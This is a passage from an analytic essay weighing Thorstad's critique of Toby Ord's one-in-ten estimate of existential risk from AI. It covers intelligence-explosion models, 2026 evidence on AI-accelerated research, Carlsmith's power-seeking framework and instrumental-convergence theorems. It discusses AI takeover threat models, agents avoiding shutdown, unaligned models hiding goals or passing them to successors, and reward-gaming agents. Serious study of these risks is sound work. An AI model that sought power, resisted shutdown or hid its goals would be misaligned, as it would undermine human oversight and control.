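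*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two feedback loops to the basic economic model. Advances in one field of research raise productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Both loops can offset diminishing returns. In a related model, described in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. That low figure depends on assuming that slow progress in tasks only humans can do never holds back the rest, which comes close to assuming that the objection is wrong.

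Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects these slow tasks, which he calls weak links, to delay large economic gains until AI can do the vast majority of them. But they may not delay the dangers, because an attacker who used AI to damage one weak link, such as the financial system, could do great harm long before AI transformed the economy. The bottleneck argument is therefore less reassuring about AI risk in general than about an intelligence explosion.

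In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The amount of thinking AI systems can do has been growing hundreds of times faster than the human research workforce. Once AI's contribution rivals that of human researchers, they argue, total research effort will surge. Part of AI's growth comes from companies building more chips, so the argument does not depend on software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips. Shortages of chips, power or laboratory experiments could still slow progress.

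In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a 60% chance that software-driven self-improvement would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one. The estimate is only as reliable as their judgements about the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of efficiency. But it shows that defenders of fast self-improvement mostly have in mind something far smaller than infinite growth.

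### What AI progress in 2026 adds

AI has become much better at research. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. This bears on Thorstad's argument that good ideas get harder to find, because it shows that AI can make discoveries that people had failed to make. The proof is evidence of greater ability, but it does not show AI improving itself. A computer can also check a mathematical proof cheaply, whereas testing an idea for a better AI system may take an expensive training run.

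OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, bear more directly on the dispute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed this loss for 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

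The speed-up is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which progress slows as ideas run out. But Thorstad's claim is about progress per unit of effort, and the loss curve does not show how much effort OpenAI put in. gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not require self-improvement in *gw's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. This explanation is at least as plausible as AI-driven research.

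Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into intelligence, which Thorstad argues grows more slowly than computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Conversely, broader capability indices have not shown the break in trend that appears in OpenAI's loss data. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

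Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, more than additional computing power, have driven the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This weakens Thorstad's argument from physical limits, since AI can improve a great deal even if transistors stop shrinking. It also counts against Thorstad's suggestion that there may be little room left to improve software. But Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the bottleneck objection. The progress he described also came from all causes, including the work of human researchers.

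Progress on broader measures of capability also sped up, but the timing suggests another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at that time. The blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Some observers credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but if each company sped up only once, and by a similar amount, Anthropic may simply have adopted the new training methods later.

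The most direct evidence of self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. AI is therefore helping to build its successors, although the gain in research is probably much smaller than the gain in code, as one would expect from Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Even if researchers are twice as productive, progress may not be twice as fast if they are waiting for experiments.

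METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's models. The data fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The author suspected that using Mythos inside the company explained part of the faster pace, but would have expected a longer delay before it had an effect. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even with access to that evidence, the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

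## Whether the estimate stands without an intelligence explosion

If Thorstad is right that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, how much this lowers Ord's one-in-ten estimate depends on how dangerous AI would be if it improved more slowly.

### Splitting the estimate in two

Any estimate of the risk from AI this century is the sum of two parts:

total risk = P(explosion) × risk given an explosion + P(no explosion) × risk without one

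Ord did not divide his estimate this way in 2020, when self-improvement played only a small part in his argument. The table shows two invented ways to reach about 10%.

| Case | P(explosion) | Risk given an explosion | Risk without one | Total risk | Total if P(explosion) falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 32% | 30% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.8% |

An explosion is equally dangerous in both cases, but cutting its probability to 1% leaves about half of the total risk in case A and less than a tenth in case B. How much Thorstad's argument matters to Ord's estimate therefore depends on the risk without an explosion.

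The last column slightly understates the remaining risk. It holds the risk without an explosion fixed, but that risk is an average over futures with AGI and futures without it. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AGI may arrive, so a person he persuades could think AGI is as likely as before but expect slower progress afterwards. If the chance of AGI stays at Ord's 50% and all the risk comes from AGI, the remaining total risk is about 7% in case A and 1.2% in case B.

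### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk from AI without assuming a singularity, but he thinks they face three hurdles that Bostrom's argument avoided.

Bostrom expected a single project to pull so far ahead that its AI could dominate the world, but he acknowledged that a slower takeoff would give rivals more time to compete and humanity more time to react. Slower progress therefore makes it harder to argue that one system would dominate. It is less of a problem for Ord's conclusion, because people could also lose control to many AI systems, even if no single one dominated.

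Defenders of the estimate must also show that less powerful systems could cause an existential catastrophe. An AI system that hacks banks, manipulates voters or misfires weapons could do terrible harm without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Citing *The Precipice*, Thorstad notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all the world's nuclear weapons would probably fall far short. The comparison works better for extinction than for permanent loss of control, which is mostly what Ord has in mind, because nuclear weapons can't govern the survivors. But Thorstad is right that defenders of the estimate have to explain how a loss of control would become permanent.

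Finally, if the threat is distant, the case for acting now is weaker. Safety research on today's systems might be useless for later ones, and future generations will probably be richer and better informed. This affects what people should do now, but it gives no reason to lower Ord's probability. Slow self-improvement also doesn't by itself make the threat distant, since AGI could arrive soon and then improve slowly.

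### Carlsmith's argument

Thorstad's main example of an argument that doesn't rely on the singularity is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. He put less emphasis than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement and did not think the argument required a sudden takeoff.

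Carlsmith's estimate, which covers a shorter period than Ord's, therefore gives Ord's number some support without depending on an intelligence explosion. But Carlsmith did not rule out an explosion, so his figure is not quite an estimate of the risk without one.

Thorstad criticized Carlsmith's report in Parts 6 to 8 of his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. In Part 2, he argues that Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change is poorly supported. The posts on Carlsmith are more relevant to AI, but they don't directly address Ord's chapter.

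Open Philanthropy had also invited Thorstad and others to review a draft of the report. In December 2021, Carlsmith published their reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, along with each reviewer's probabilities for his six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at reasonable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 75% |
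| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 20% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that will | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
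| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad's overall estimate is about one in 4.5 million, more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. He was more confident than Carlsmith that the necessary technology would exist, but he thought it 400 times less likely that safe systems would be much harder to build and 80 times less likely that damaging power-seeking would lead to permanent disempowerment. Those last two premises account for most of the gap.

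The speed of self-improvement matters mainly to the second of these disagreements. Even if Thorstad had accepted Carlsmith's 40% estimate for permanent disempowerment, his total would have been only about one in 57,000. In 2021, at least, his low estimate depended more on optimism about alignment than on doubts about an intelligence explosion.

Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave more weight to how quickly AI might improve. He estimated a total risk of 0.5%, partly because he thought people could correct failures fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception. Other reviewers were far more worried, and Nate Soares put the total above 77%.

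### From useful power to catastrophic power

Both Ord and Carlsmith rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give agents reasons to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea combines claims of very different strength:

- **Goal Realization:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
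- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad has little objection to Goal Realization, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

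One objection is that an unaligned system may not care about such things. Thorstad answers that systems can be unaligned in trivial ways. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or cares so much about something else that it would accept disempowering humans to get it.

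Many AI systems have learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples are weak evidence about advanced AI because the systems were so simple. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

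This counts against the old picture of a machine that takes a crude instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people meant, but it is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. Ord worries that a system could fully understand what people want and still pursue something else, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them.

### A mathematical argument for seeking power

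In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a form of instrumental convergence. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, and in four of them the agent must stay on to reach the best outcome. Turner's theorems generalize this result. Under most rearrangements of an agent's values, choices that keep more options open tend to be best, however much the agent cares about the distant future.

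Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. An agent might keep its options open in order to help people. He also says the same mathematics would give the opposite result if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Because Dreamland contains so many options, the theorems imply that most agents would tend to go there.

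If that is true, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is false because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, counting options is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Either way, the theorems don't establish a lasting threat.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that developers do not pick an AI system's values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he avoided becoming one only by luck. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and training could do the same for AI. This is a good objection to the theorems, but it doesn't establish how reliably training gives AI systems the values developers intend.

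### How easy takeover would have to be

Carlsmith came to agree with part of this criticism. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he argued that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on systems that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. He credited Thorstad and several others with raising similar objections, and in the comments on the post he called instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report.

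His new framework compares an AI system's best plan for takeover with its best peaceful alternative. Leaving aside any reluctance to lie or kill along the way, takeover is the better choice for the system if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

where *p* is its chance of success, and *S*, *F* and *B* are the values it places on success, failure and the peaceful alternative. Suppose success is worth 100 to the system and failure is worth 0. If the peaceful alternative is worth 90, the system needs a better than 90% chance of success. If the alternative is worth only 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

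Bostrom imagined a system that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Carlsmith points out that this plan looks much less attractive if there is even a 1% chance that people will respond by destroying the paperclip. An aversion to lying or killing could also stop a system with only a few routes to power, but a much more capable system might find a route that requires neither.

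Carlsmith still concludes that AI might seek power. He argues that more agents will take power as it becomes easier to take. Most people would not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

Slow progress could therefore reduce the risk as well as delay it. Systems that could not easily take over would have more reason to cooperate, and Carlsmith hopes people could use them to improve alignment research and computer security before much stronger systems arrive. But this protection lasts only while takeover is difficult, and years of ordinary research might produce a system that could take over easily, even without an intelligence explosion.

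### Ord's views in 2026

Ord now says that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Wiblin (2026), he describes a gradual process in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together, with AI taking over coding and simple experiments first. Choosing which experiments to run and inventing new approaches may be harder to automate. Even if AI could do all of this, progress might level off as the problems became more complex.

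Ord was impressed by an AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but said current systems had not shown the creativity to invent new concepts. He said this three months before the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Aaronson discussed in October. Moshkovitz said that proof used a completely new construction. Ord thinks gradual self-improvement looks somewhat safer than the older idea of a program rapidly rewriting itself, because people could monitor the systems and correct mistakes along the way.

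He still sees four dangers in a temporary speed-up. He gave three in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: safety research could fall behind, warnings could be missed, and one developer could become dominant. The fourth is that an unaligned model could pass on its goals while helping to design its successor, which could compromise a whole line of increasingly powerful systems. This fourth danger would require AI to do much of the design work, but it wouldn't require progress to keep accelerating.

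Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. By that he means AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century. If that range leaves a 10% chance on each side, he puts the chance of such AI within a century above 50% but below 90%. Multiplying that chance by the 20% risk he gave in 2020 would give a total risk of 10% to 18%. To keep the total at 10% with a 90% chance of transformative AI, he would have to lower the 20% figure to about 11%.

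These totals are inferences, and the published summary of the interview gives no figure to replace one in ten. But Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence even though he thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, which suggests that his view is closer to case A than to case B.

### Whether a 1% risk would be enough

A defender of Ord's priorities might say that the exact number hardly matters. Ord told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths (1% of roughly eight billion people), more than in the Second World War, before counting future generations. That calculation covers only extinction, while Ord's one in ten also includes futures in which people survive but lose control.

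Longtermists count the value of everyone who might live in the future, which can make a tiny reduction in existential risk look enormously valuable. Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such calculations often ignore background risk, the other dangers humanity would still face after avoiding a particular one.

The value of reducing AI risk this century can depend heavily on the risk in later centuries. Suppose the total risk is Ord's one in six, both this century and in every later one. Humanity can then expect to survive about five more centuries, and removing the ten percentage points he attributes to AI this century would add only 0.6 centuries. If humanity would instead be safe after surviving this century and last another million years, the same reduction would add about 1,000 centuries to its expected survival.

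Thorstad also objects to confusing the risk in one period with the risk over humanity's whole future. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries would be about one in 80 million. Raising that chance by one percentage point would be vastly harder than cutting this century's risk by one point. The remaining mistake is to neglect population dynamics. Some estimates are based on as many future people as the available resources can support, but populations may stop growing long before that.

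Many longtermists answer the point about background risk with the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% chance that this hypothesis is true could make the expected value of reducing risk very large.

Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that the 1% needs an argument. People can invent any number of high-stakes futures, such as one in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them deserve probabilities far below 1%. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several strong claims, including a fall in risk of perhaps four or five orders of magnitude that lasts for a million years or more. Chappell responds that he was explaining how expected value works, and that the hypothesis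 is far more credible than eternal carols. His point about expected value is correct, but a reader who thinks the probability is negligible has no reason to change that estimate.

None of this affects Ord's figure of 80 million expected deaths, which includes only people alive today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill have suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone, the money would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. By the probabilities Thorstad gave in 2021, even removing the entire risk from power-seeking AI would save fewer than 2,000 present lives in expectation.
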